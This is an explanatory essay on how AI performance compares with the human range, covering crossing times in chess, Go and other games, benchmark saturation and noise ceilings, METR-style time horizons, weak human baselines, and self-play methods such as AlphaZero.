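# After AI reaches human level: when progress races past people and when it plateaus

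## What "human level", "overshoot" and "plateau" mean

Artificial intelligence has overtaken people at very different speeds in different fields. As late as September 2015, no Go program had beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) recalls taking this as evidence that AI would rush past human level. Chess programs, however, took about 49 years to go from beginner's play to a rating above every human's, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Once AI matches competent people at a task, what decides whether it soon surpasses the best of them, takes decades to catch them, or stays near expert level? The answer matters for safety because, as the online discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*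 points out, the width of the range of human ability determines how long people have between AI that matters to the economy and AI that could threaten their existence.

The two cases are more alike than they look. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Katja Grace (2020) reports that Go programs already played better than beginners by 1987. Counting from beginner level, as the half-century figure for chess does, Go took more than 30 years. Some of the disagreement about whether progress is fast or slow comes from people counting from different starting points, and a few definitions help to keep these measures distinct.

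The *human range* on a task is the span of performance from a competent person to the best person alive. An AI system reaches *parity* when it matches a stated group of people on a stated test. The *crossing time* is the number of years AI takes to go from matching competent people to beating the best. *Overshoot* is progress beyond the best person. Its size is how far above the best person AI gets, and its delay is how long after parity this happens. A *plateau* is a lasting slowdown in real performance. It differs from *saturation*, in which the leading systems all score so near the top of a test that it no longer separates them, though they may still be improving.

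Chess shows how large overshoot can be. Players' strength is measured by Elo rating, and a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to take a share of the points equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best program in July 2020 was rated 3558. This 676-point gap implies that the program would take about 98% of the points. The figure is rough because people and programs earned these ratings against different opponents, but no plausible correction would make the match close.

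### Human level compared with whom

"Human level" can refer to at least four thresholds: an untrained person, the median professional, the best individual and the best team. These are far apart in forecasting world events. AI forecasters now consistently beat the general public in open tournaments, roughly match active human forecasters and still trail teams of top professionals, according to *Save 2050* (2026). One could therefore accurately call AI forecasting superhuman, human-level or subhuman, depending on the comparison group. Even "superforecaster" is ambiguous. Recent studies use it for the combined predictions of several experts, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, although it sounds like a term for one gifted person. A program could beat every member of such a group individually and still lose to their average prediction,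 because averaging partly cancels individual errors.

A claim that AI has reached human level therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a threshold, which requires deciding which people to test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. A system at the median outperforms half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile outperforms almost all of it. Burnell and colleagues also consider a stricter standard, the sample's best score, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify and that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. A thousand adults chosen at random, for example, will almost certainly include no chess grandmaster.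 The top of the human range is easiest to locate where people already compete and keep ratings, which is one reason games appear so often in this subject.

"Expert" needs the same care. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, their specific fields of expertise and how they were recruited. It also warns that small groups give noisy baselines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical comparison in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. The result is real for generalists working under those conditions, but it leaves open how the system compares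 with a specialist or a hospital team.

Whether an AI counts as human level depends as much on the test conditions as on which people it is compared with. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Margondai and colleagues report that the top agents covered by a 2025 survey scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. The choice of test can also shift the date of parity by years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but AI Impacts found that the best program's rating did not pass the best human rating until 2006. Either year is defensible as the date of parity with the best individual, as long as the test is specified.

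A badly made comparison cannot show whether programs or people are ahead. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that programs had surpassed people at understanding language, and concluded that flaws in the tests and the human baselines left those claims unsupported. It also acknowledged that, because of the same flaws, nobody could show that people were still ahead.

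### Three intervals, often confused

The history of AI on a task has three periods: from the first attempts to competent human level, across the human range, and from the best human to far beyond. A short period can be followed by a long one. In chess, the first period hardly existed, because the first complete program, in 1957, seems to have already played like a beginner. Crossing the human range took decades, and programs were still improving 14 years after they passed the best human rating.

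AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, measures from beginner level, so its crossing times are longer than they would be under the definition above. The difference is small for chess, where *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, reports that the climb from a rating of 1300, somewhat below the average player, to 2800 took roughly forty years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that poker programs played almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, which makes it difficult to date when they passed the average player. Some crossings were quick regardless of the starting point. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that image recognition went from untrained to trained human level in three years on one standard test.

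Margondai and colleagues find that where AI has recently crossed an expert baseline, it has repeatedly gone from well below the baseline to at or above it in one to two years. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 39% in late 2023, while experts with or pursuing doctorates scored 65%. Within about a year, the best models had passed the experts. These intervals end at an expert baseline, whereas chess's 49 years end above the best player in the world, so comparing them doesn't show that crossing times have fallen sharply, though they may have.

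### Is the human range narrow?

The question of what happens after human level grew out of an older dispute about how much human abilities differ. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) contrasted two drawings of a scale of intelligence. The usual one runs from the village idiot at the bottom to Einstein at the top. The one he preferred puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that continues a long way to the right. He argued that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to one design, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far to the right.

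The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same picture to predict how quickly AI would pass human level. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he said, "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." He imagined that AI would take many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, but only a few moments after that to surpass the physicist Ed Witten.

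Inferring a timetable from brain anatomy assumes that the effort of building a mind grows with the distance between brain designs, which anatomy alone does not show. AI Impacts disputes this assumption with an argument from genetics. Harmful mutations enter the population in every generation, so people would differ in ability however hard or easy it was to design a better brain. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but the damage does not show how hard the machine would be to improve. A brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a living one, yet nobody would suppose that an engineer who had built the first had nearly built the second. This argument weakens both the case for a quick crossing of the human range based on similar brains and the case for a slow one based on wide differences between people.

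In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) found that chess programs took about four decades to pass through the range of human ability, and backgammon programs about two. Go programs had not yet reached the top of the range when she wrote but were improving gradually, and machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving through it slowly. She found fewer clear cases of machines crossing the range within years, and the most obvious were easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. She inferred that general AI would also take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. If many skills each pass slowly through the human range at different times, their combination should not improve suddenly.

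Grace gave reasons to doubt her own extrapolation. Her best evidence came from board games, which are similar enough that all of them could be exceptions. Faster hardware may have driven progress in chess and Go, while general AI might depend on better algorithms or more data, which could arrive at a different pace. The method people use to think might also improve faster with added computing power than chess programs do. Doubling the hardware made a chess program only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, which by the formula above raises its expected score against its former self from 50% to between 54% and 59%. For brains, she estimated roughly 300 points per doubling of size, or an expected score of 85%. Brain size varies by about 10% around its average, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Because brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third,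 that corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess skill, those two standard deviations are worth roughly 300 points. Grace called each of these correlations problematic, and the calculation also extends a weak relationship among ordinary people to brain sizes far beyond any of theirs. It is therefore poor evidence that past progress is a misleading guide, though it shows how it could be.

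The most probing reply to Grace concerns training. A commenter on her post noted that strong chess players are usually both intelligent and highly practised, and that practice might explain almost all of the gap between players. If a language model with broad general knowledge were given extra training on British history, its history scores would rise a great deal. AI might even take twenty years to cover that difference, but we would learn little about general intelligence from it. Barnett (2019), in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, develops this idea by separating competence from the ability to learn. Carlsen has played chess for hours a day since he was five and Barnett has barely played, so the gap between them is mostly one of competence. Most people, but no mice, could learn what Carlsen learned at least tolerably well. Barnett attributes the remaining differences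 between equally practised people to small faults, much as a hundred identical machines would perform differently if each had a different broken part. He describes the claim as testable but offers no test of it.

If the reply is right, the forty years of computer chess mostly measure the distance between an unpractised mind and a practised one. That would considerably weaken Grace's inference about general intelligence. It would affect the record on particular tasks much less, because grandmasters and surgeons have already trained, and a machine has to match their skill however they acquired it. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like the village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

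Alexander suggests another reason why machines might stay within the human range for a while. A task requires several abilities, and a machine may be far better than people at some and far worse at others, so its overall performance averages out within the human range. In his view, self-driving cars in 2017 had faster reflexes than any driver but coped badly with ice or animals in the road. He was puzzled that the average fell within the human range so often. One of his readers answered that people only stage contests between humans and machines where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets. The same selection affects any comparison of domains. People tend to leave out tasks where machines crossed the human range quickly, above all arithmetic, which makes progress look slower than it was overall.

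### Three candidate explanations

Tasks differ in how a machine can learn them, which may explain how quickly AI improves at each. In supervised learning, a system studies examples that come with the right answer, such as labelled photographs, and adjusts itself until its answers match. In reinforcement learning, it makes attempts, receives a reward when they go well, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies or past versions of itself. Verification cost is the time, money and human judgement needed to find out whether an attempt succeeded. Confirming a checkmate takes almost none of these, while finding out whether a new drug works may take years.

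According to the cheap-verification hypothesis, sometimes called verifier's law, AI overshoots human level on tasks where attempts can be checked quickly and reliably. On such tasks, a system can try far more approaches than any person could and keep the ones that work, including methods no human has thought of. If AI stayed near expert level for many years on a task like this, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

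According to the self-play hypothesis, AI overshoots human level quickly when it can train against itself. Its opponent is always as strong as it is, so it never runs out of practice at the right difficulty and doesn't need human examples to copy. Fast overshoot in fields without opponents would show at least that self-play isn't necessary.

According to the abundant-data hypothesis, AI progresses quickly wherever examples are plentiful. This more easily explains why AI approaches human level than why it overshoots, since a system that imitates people's answers has no obvious source of better ones. Such a system might still surpass people by combining the strengths of many of them, or by learning from measured outcomes instead of human opinions.

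Games alone cannot show which of these explanations is right. A chess program can play itself, the rules settle the result automatically, and every game adds data, so all three hypotheses predict the overshoot that occurred. Fields with only some of these features are more informative. Translation has enormous quantities of text but no easy test of quality. In programming, a computer can often check the work, but there is no opponent to play against.

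## How the choice of measure can create or hide a plateau

The usual evidence for a plateau is a curve that flattens, but whether it flattens depends partly on the scale of the chart. Suppose four successive versions of a system answer 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75% of a test's questions correctly. The gains shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5 and then 1.25, so the accuracy curve flattens. Yet the share of wrong answers halves each time, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%.

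Accuracy has to level off eventually because it cannot exceed 100%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, have no such limit, and they rise by about 0.7 with each version in the example. The Elo formula uses the same ratio on a different scale. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that one can treat each question as a game between the system and the test, which the system wins by answering correctly. Each version then gains between 120 and 130 Elo points. The last column of the table gives the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. The figures assume that each question takes a person ten minutes and that success falls with task length at the rate typical of software tasks.

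| Right answers | Wrong answers | Log-odds | Elo points above the test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.20 | 382 | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 5% | 2.94 | 512 | 5.0 hours |
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 3.66 | 636 | 11.5 hours |
| 98.75% | 1.25% | 4.37 | 759 | 26 hours |

The same four results show a slowdown when measured by accuracy, steady progress when measured in log-odds or Elo, and accelerating growth when measured in hours. The appropriate scale depends on how much errors matter. Lewis suggests that almost all of an autopilot's value may come from removing the last fraction of a percent of failures, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs on even a small share of its attempts could be transformative.

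Lewis argues that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal units, the way a thermometer measures temperature. A higher score usually means a better system, but the size of the gap between two scores has no fixed meaning. Elo comes closest in games, where being good mostly means winning. Even there, it can fail to separate the strongest players. The best chess programs draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions to find out which is stronger.

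### The noise ceiling

Answer keys contain mistakes, which lower the highest score that a good system can reach. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of the questions in the example, and a system's own mistakes almost never match the key's. Each version then scores 0.98 times its true accuracy: 88.2%, 93.1%, 95.6% and 96.8%. A perfect system would score 98%. This is the test's *noise ceiling*, the highest score that is meaningful given the mistakes in its key. Measured errors now fall from 11.8% to 6.9%, 4.5% and 3.2%. They no longer halve with each version, so progress appears to slow even when measured by error rate, although it has not slowed.

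Further gains soon become too small to distinguish from statistical noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, the fourth version scores 1.2 points below a perfect system, but the gap would have to be about 1.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With a flawless key, the gap would be 1.25 points and the threshold only about 0.7. With the flawed key, errors could keep halving after the fourth version without any later version scoring significantly higher than the fourth. A score well above 98% would be suspicious, because a system can reach it only by reproducing the key's mistakes. ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, also has errors in its labels.

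A test's ceiling is hard to estimate from scores alone. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and obtained ceilings of 94% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a version of the graduate-level science test. The same method gave an impossible 104% for HumanEval, a programming test. Each fit used ten data points or fewer. Even with more data, a ceiling of 92% could reflect either errors in the answer key or a real slowdown in progress.

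### How often tests fill up

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models. It distinguishes saturation from *stagnation*, in which the top systems are statistically tied but not close to the maximum score. Stagnation might be a real plateau, although new kinds of model, such as those trained to reason at length, have broken such ties before.

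Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce. For scores s₁ and s₅, written as fractions, on a test of n questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

S = e^(−R²)

An index S near 1 means chance could easily account for the gap, and an S near 0 means the test clearly separates the systems. On a 1,000-question test with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93%, S is 0.89. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation (an S of at least 0.7) on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, 14 of which had an S of at least 0.9.

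The index measures only how tightly the top scores cluster. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can be high even when all the systems are far below the true ceiling. Five systems scoring between 40% and 42% on the same 1,000 questions would have an index of 0.97, higher than that of the five near 95%. Some of the 29 may therefore have stagnated rather than saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart.

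The count also depends on a choice in the formula. Standard statistical practice is to divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by its square root so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. Dividing by n instead lowers the index for scores of 95% and 93% from 0.89 to 0.03. When they tried this on the real benchmarks, more than four-fifths moved to a different one of the five saturation bands, but the ranking changed little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

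Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they considered all the factors together. Saturation rose modestly with age, from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. The effect of test size is partly built in, because having more questions lowers the index even when the scores stay the same. Keeping the questions private made no reliable difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private. Asking for open-ended answers instead of offering fixed choices also made no reliable difference, in a comparison with about 30 benchmarks on each side. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

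### Scales that join many tests

A question reveals most about a system when its difficulty is close to the system's ability, an assumption that *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses to model how tests become less useful. Questions that all leading systems get right, or all get wrong, do not help rank them. As systems improve, fewer of a fixed test's questions help distinguish between them.

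Item response models get around this by putting many tests on one scale. Exam designers use them for people, and the research group Epoch AI uses one for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. If enough models have taken both an old test and a newer, harder one, the scale continues past the old test's ceiling. In autumn 2026 the index put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

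The units of such a scale come from the S-shaped curve σ, which the modeller chooses. The calculation assumes that every benchmark follows a shifted or stretched version of this curve. Lewis considers this assumption doubtful, and without it the scores would give little more than a ranking. A straight line on the index is therefore weak evidence that ability is growing steadily. The index is better for checking whether newer models still beat older ones after scores on individual tests have neared their maximum.

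### How a time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, took another way around the ceiling of a fixed test and asked how long a task an AI can handle. They worked at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

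p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the typical β for software and research tasks is about 0.6. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for ten hours.

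A time horizon can keep growing after AI has matched people on short tasks, as long as there are longer tasks to try, but it is much less suited to measuring overshoot. A task has a length only if somebody can do it or credibly estimate how long it would take, which excludes tasks no human can do. Pass-or-fail scoring also gives an agent no extra credit for outperforming the best expert.

The method also requires that longer tasks be harder for AI, but questions about longer videos are only slightly harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long, and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that this was because long videos contain long irrelevant stretches, so it tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant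 footage. Success still had little or no relationship with the length of that footage. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video need not involve more steps than a question about a short one. It discards time horizons for a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28.

Human time is an uneven guide to difficulty even for software tasks. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Rapid growth in the horizon may just mean that AI has reached a range where longer tasks are not much harder.

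When a model nears the limit of a benchmark's tasks, its accuracy score levels off, but its estimated time horizon becomes erratic. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate can even fall when a model's results improve. When METR (2026) replaced the model's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve now fitted the data. In November 2026 METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

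Hours are also a poor unit for comparing one advance with another. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. Lewis observes that if hours measured ability directly, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. The data also don't settle the shape of the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no sign that growth is slowing. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis using an item response model, found that four growth curves fit equally well, including one that eventually levels off. A plateau that begins after the latest models would not show up in either analysis.

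### Weak human baselines

An estimate of when AI matched human performance is only as reliable as the human scores it is based on. Akhtar and colleagues left human performance out of their definition of saturation because, they note, citing Wei and colleagues (2025), human baselines are often unavailable, inconsistently measured or impossible to obtain in full.

METR documents its human baselines more thoroughly than most, but they are still rough. Its specialists have about five years' relevant experience on average, but METR (2026) expects top engineers to be faster. The specialists also start without the background knowledge of someone already working on a project, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two hours. METR estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For most of the longer tasks, there is no time from a successful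 human attempt, so researchers estimate one. The evidence can be even thinner for tasks other than METR's own. For one set of competition mathematics problems, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa got human times by attempting a sample himself.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human participants. The result is extremely sensitive to how hard those participants tried. The headline figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. In the discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the analyst says this falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

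Poor baselines distort the level of a trend more than its slope. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting these failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, while no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, that could change the slope as well, but this has not been tested. The level matters a great deal for the crossing time. If a baseline is set too low, AI appears to reach parity early and then linger near human level, while it makes progress that a better baseline would have placed below parity.

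Unequal test conditions can also shift the point at which AI matches people, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report every difference between the human test and the AI test. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks for a human baseline only if the benchmark's makers explain how they obtained it.

### Checking whether a plateau is real

The quickest check is to redraw a flat accuracy curve as error rates, after subtracting the errors that the answer key causes. In the worked example, subtracting 2 points from the measured errors leaves 9.8%, 4.9%, 2.45% and 1.225%, which halve each time, as the true errors do. To estimate the key's error rate, experts have to recheck a random sample of questions. They should also look closely at the questions that all the best systems fail. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the most frequently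 failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

Comparing two systems question by question can show that one is better even when their overall scores are statistically tied. In the example, the fourth version and a perfect system get different marks on about 12 of the 1,000 questions, and the perfect system is right on every one of those 12 or so. Two equally good systems would produce such a one-sided result less than once in a thousand comparisons.

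New, harder questions of the same kind are a stronger test. If systems that tied on the old questions now get different scores, the old test was saturated. If they still tie at scores well below the noise ceiling, progress may have stalled. But models released within a few months of each other can't establish a lasting slowdown, because the tie has to persist through several generations of systems and changes in training method.

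The new test also has to be large enough to detect the progress that seems to be missing. If errors in the example halved once more, true accuracy would rise from 98.75% to about 99.4%, and the measured score would rise by 0.6 points. With 1,000 questions, the two overall scores would have to differ by about 1.5 points for the gap to be statistically significant, so a flat result on a test of that size would not be evidence that progress had stopped.

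## Self-play: board games, card games and video games

Games avoid most of the measurement problems that complicate other comparisons between AI and people. A match has no answer key that could contain mistakes and no maximum score that a player could reach. Self-play has also had its clearest successes in games, so if it explains why AI goes past human level, the evidence should appear there.

### How AlphaZero learns

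The best-known self-play program is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It started from random moves and was given the rules of each game but no human games to learn from (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each legal move, which is its guess at how good the move is, and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

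1. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions in earlier simulations and moves it has rarely tried.
2. The share of simulations that began with each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π. The program draws its move from π, and does this for both sides until the game ends.
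3. The rules determine the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network so that v moves towards z and p moves towards π. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

The fourth step reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second, a sum over all moves a, penalises the network for giving low probability to moves the search preferred. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small, which makes it less likely to memorise particular games.

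Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%. A few simulations try it and reach winning positions, so later simulations try it more often, until it accounts for 60% of them. Training then moves the network's probability from 2% towards 60%. In similar positions, the network will now give the sacrifice a higher probability from the start, so the search can look further ahead. Each round of training therefore gives the next search a better starting point.

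In self-play, both players use the same network, so the opponent improves as fast as the learner. Evenly matched games are also the most informative. Ignoring draws, the result of a game between equals carries one bit of information, while a result that was 99% certain beforehand carries about 0.08 bits on average. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every time and learns little about which moves were better.

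Self-play also removes the limit that comes with imitating people. AlphaZero's training targets come from its own search and the results of its games, so they improve as the program does. They don't depend on how well people play, so training works the same way after the program surpasses human players.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 4 hours of training. It overtook the shogi champion Elmo in under 2 hours, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 8. These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. One such chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many chess games as they did in 4 hours. In 100-game matches after training, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo. The same training method worked for all three games, but a network trained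 on chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

### How long each game took

Training AlphaZero took hours, but people had been writing game programs for decades before anyone found a method that worked so well. AI Impacts' crossing times measure those decades, starting from when programs reached beginner level.

| Game | Beginner level | Best people passed | Years between | Afterwards |
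|---|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | Perfect play in 2007 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | Still improving in 2026 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | Large gain within months |
| StarCraft | 1998 | Not shown; high professional level about 2019 | about 21 | |

Chess programs improved almost as fast after passing the best humans as before. The top program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had a rating of 1631 in 1984. In 2006 Rybka reached 2902, the first rating above any human's, and by 2019 the top program had reached 3529. The top rating therefore rose about 58 points a year before 2006 and 48 a year from then to 2019. It rose only 13 points between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, when the list closed. This slowdown may reflect draws more than a plateau. Pohl (2026), who tests engines from openings chosen to produce fewer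 draws, measured a gain of 94 points between the Stockfish releases of June 2023 and September 2026.

AI progress in Go was faster at the end. Grace dates AI's passing of the best human players to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May. A version announced that October, which learned only by self-play, won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a gain of about 363 Elo points.

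Draughts programs went from superhuman to perfect play in 13 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Geller's *Checkmate for checkers* (2007) reported the result, a program that nobody can beat. Progress stopped because perfect play left no errors to remove, although a program could still get better at beating opponents who make mistakes.

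Hidden information makes self-play harder. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always switches to whatever beats its latest self will cycle through rock, paper and scissors for ever. One remedy is regret matching. After each round, the program works out how much better or worse each alternative would have done and adds the difference to that option's running total, called its regret. In the next round, it chooses among the options with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. The strategy may keep changing, but its average over all rounds approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each option a third of the time. In the worst case, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many rounds. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the guarantee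 of convergence covers only two-player games with opposed interests and a few other special classes.

In 2017, the poker program Libratus used a method from this family to beat champions at two-player poker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes its aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which were not then part of top-level play. A program that had only copied professionals would have been unlikely to make them.

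Evidence of overshoot is weaker for StarCraft, a real-time war game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals at StarCraft II in December 2018, but many observers said that it won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any person can. Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. DeepMind limited a later version to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move the camera as people do. That version ranked above 99.8% of players, according to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, which leaves room for people above it. AlphaStar had also studied replays of professional matches before playing against itself, so it is not a pure case of self-play.

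OpenAI's 2019 program for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, learned by self-play, but Bakhtin and colleagues point out that experts carefully designed extra rewards to guide it.

People stayed ahead of AI longest in Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. A Texas hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. DeepMind spent millions of dollars on a self-play program for Stratego, published in 2022, but top players remained better. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a later program, Ataraxos, built for a few thousand dollars. In 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Counting draws as half, that is 85% of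 the points, or a lead of about 300 Elo. Niemeijer could study the program's habits between games, but it could not adapt to his. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

The main change was in the training of Ataraxos, which made large changes to its strategy under a strong stabilising penalty early on, then reduced both together. This damped the rock-paper-scissors cycling while allowing steady improvement. The 2022 program also had exact rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as its makers could run, but it fell short of the best human players. Even in a game well suited to self-play, programs can remain below the best humans until someone finds the right algorithm.

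### How far past people

Chess allows the best comparison between overshoot and the human range. AI Impacts cites 1500 as the rating of an average player, which is 1,382 points below Carlsen's record of 2882. The best program of July 2020 was rated 676 points above Carlsen, so the overshoot was about half the width of the human range. If the range is measured from beginner level, at 800, it is 2,082 points wide and the overshoot is about a third of it.

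These fractions are approximate because Elo ratings describe only differences between players in the same pool. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about a game between engines. Only games between engines and people can link engine ratings to human ratings. The Swedish association used such games to set its scale in 2000, when its top program was still near 2600, and the last major match between a person and a program took place in 2006. Ratings above 3000 are based on long chains of games between engines.

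An engine's rating depends on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, each for a different variant of chess with shuffled starting positions. Pohl calls his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines no longer have realistic Elo ratings on the human scale.

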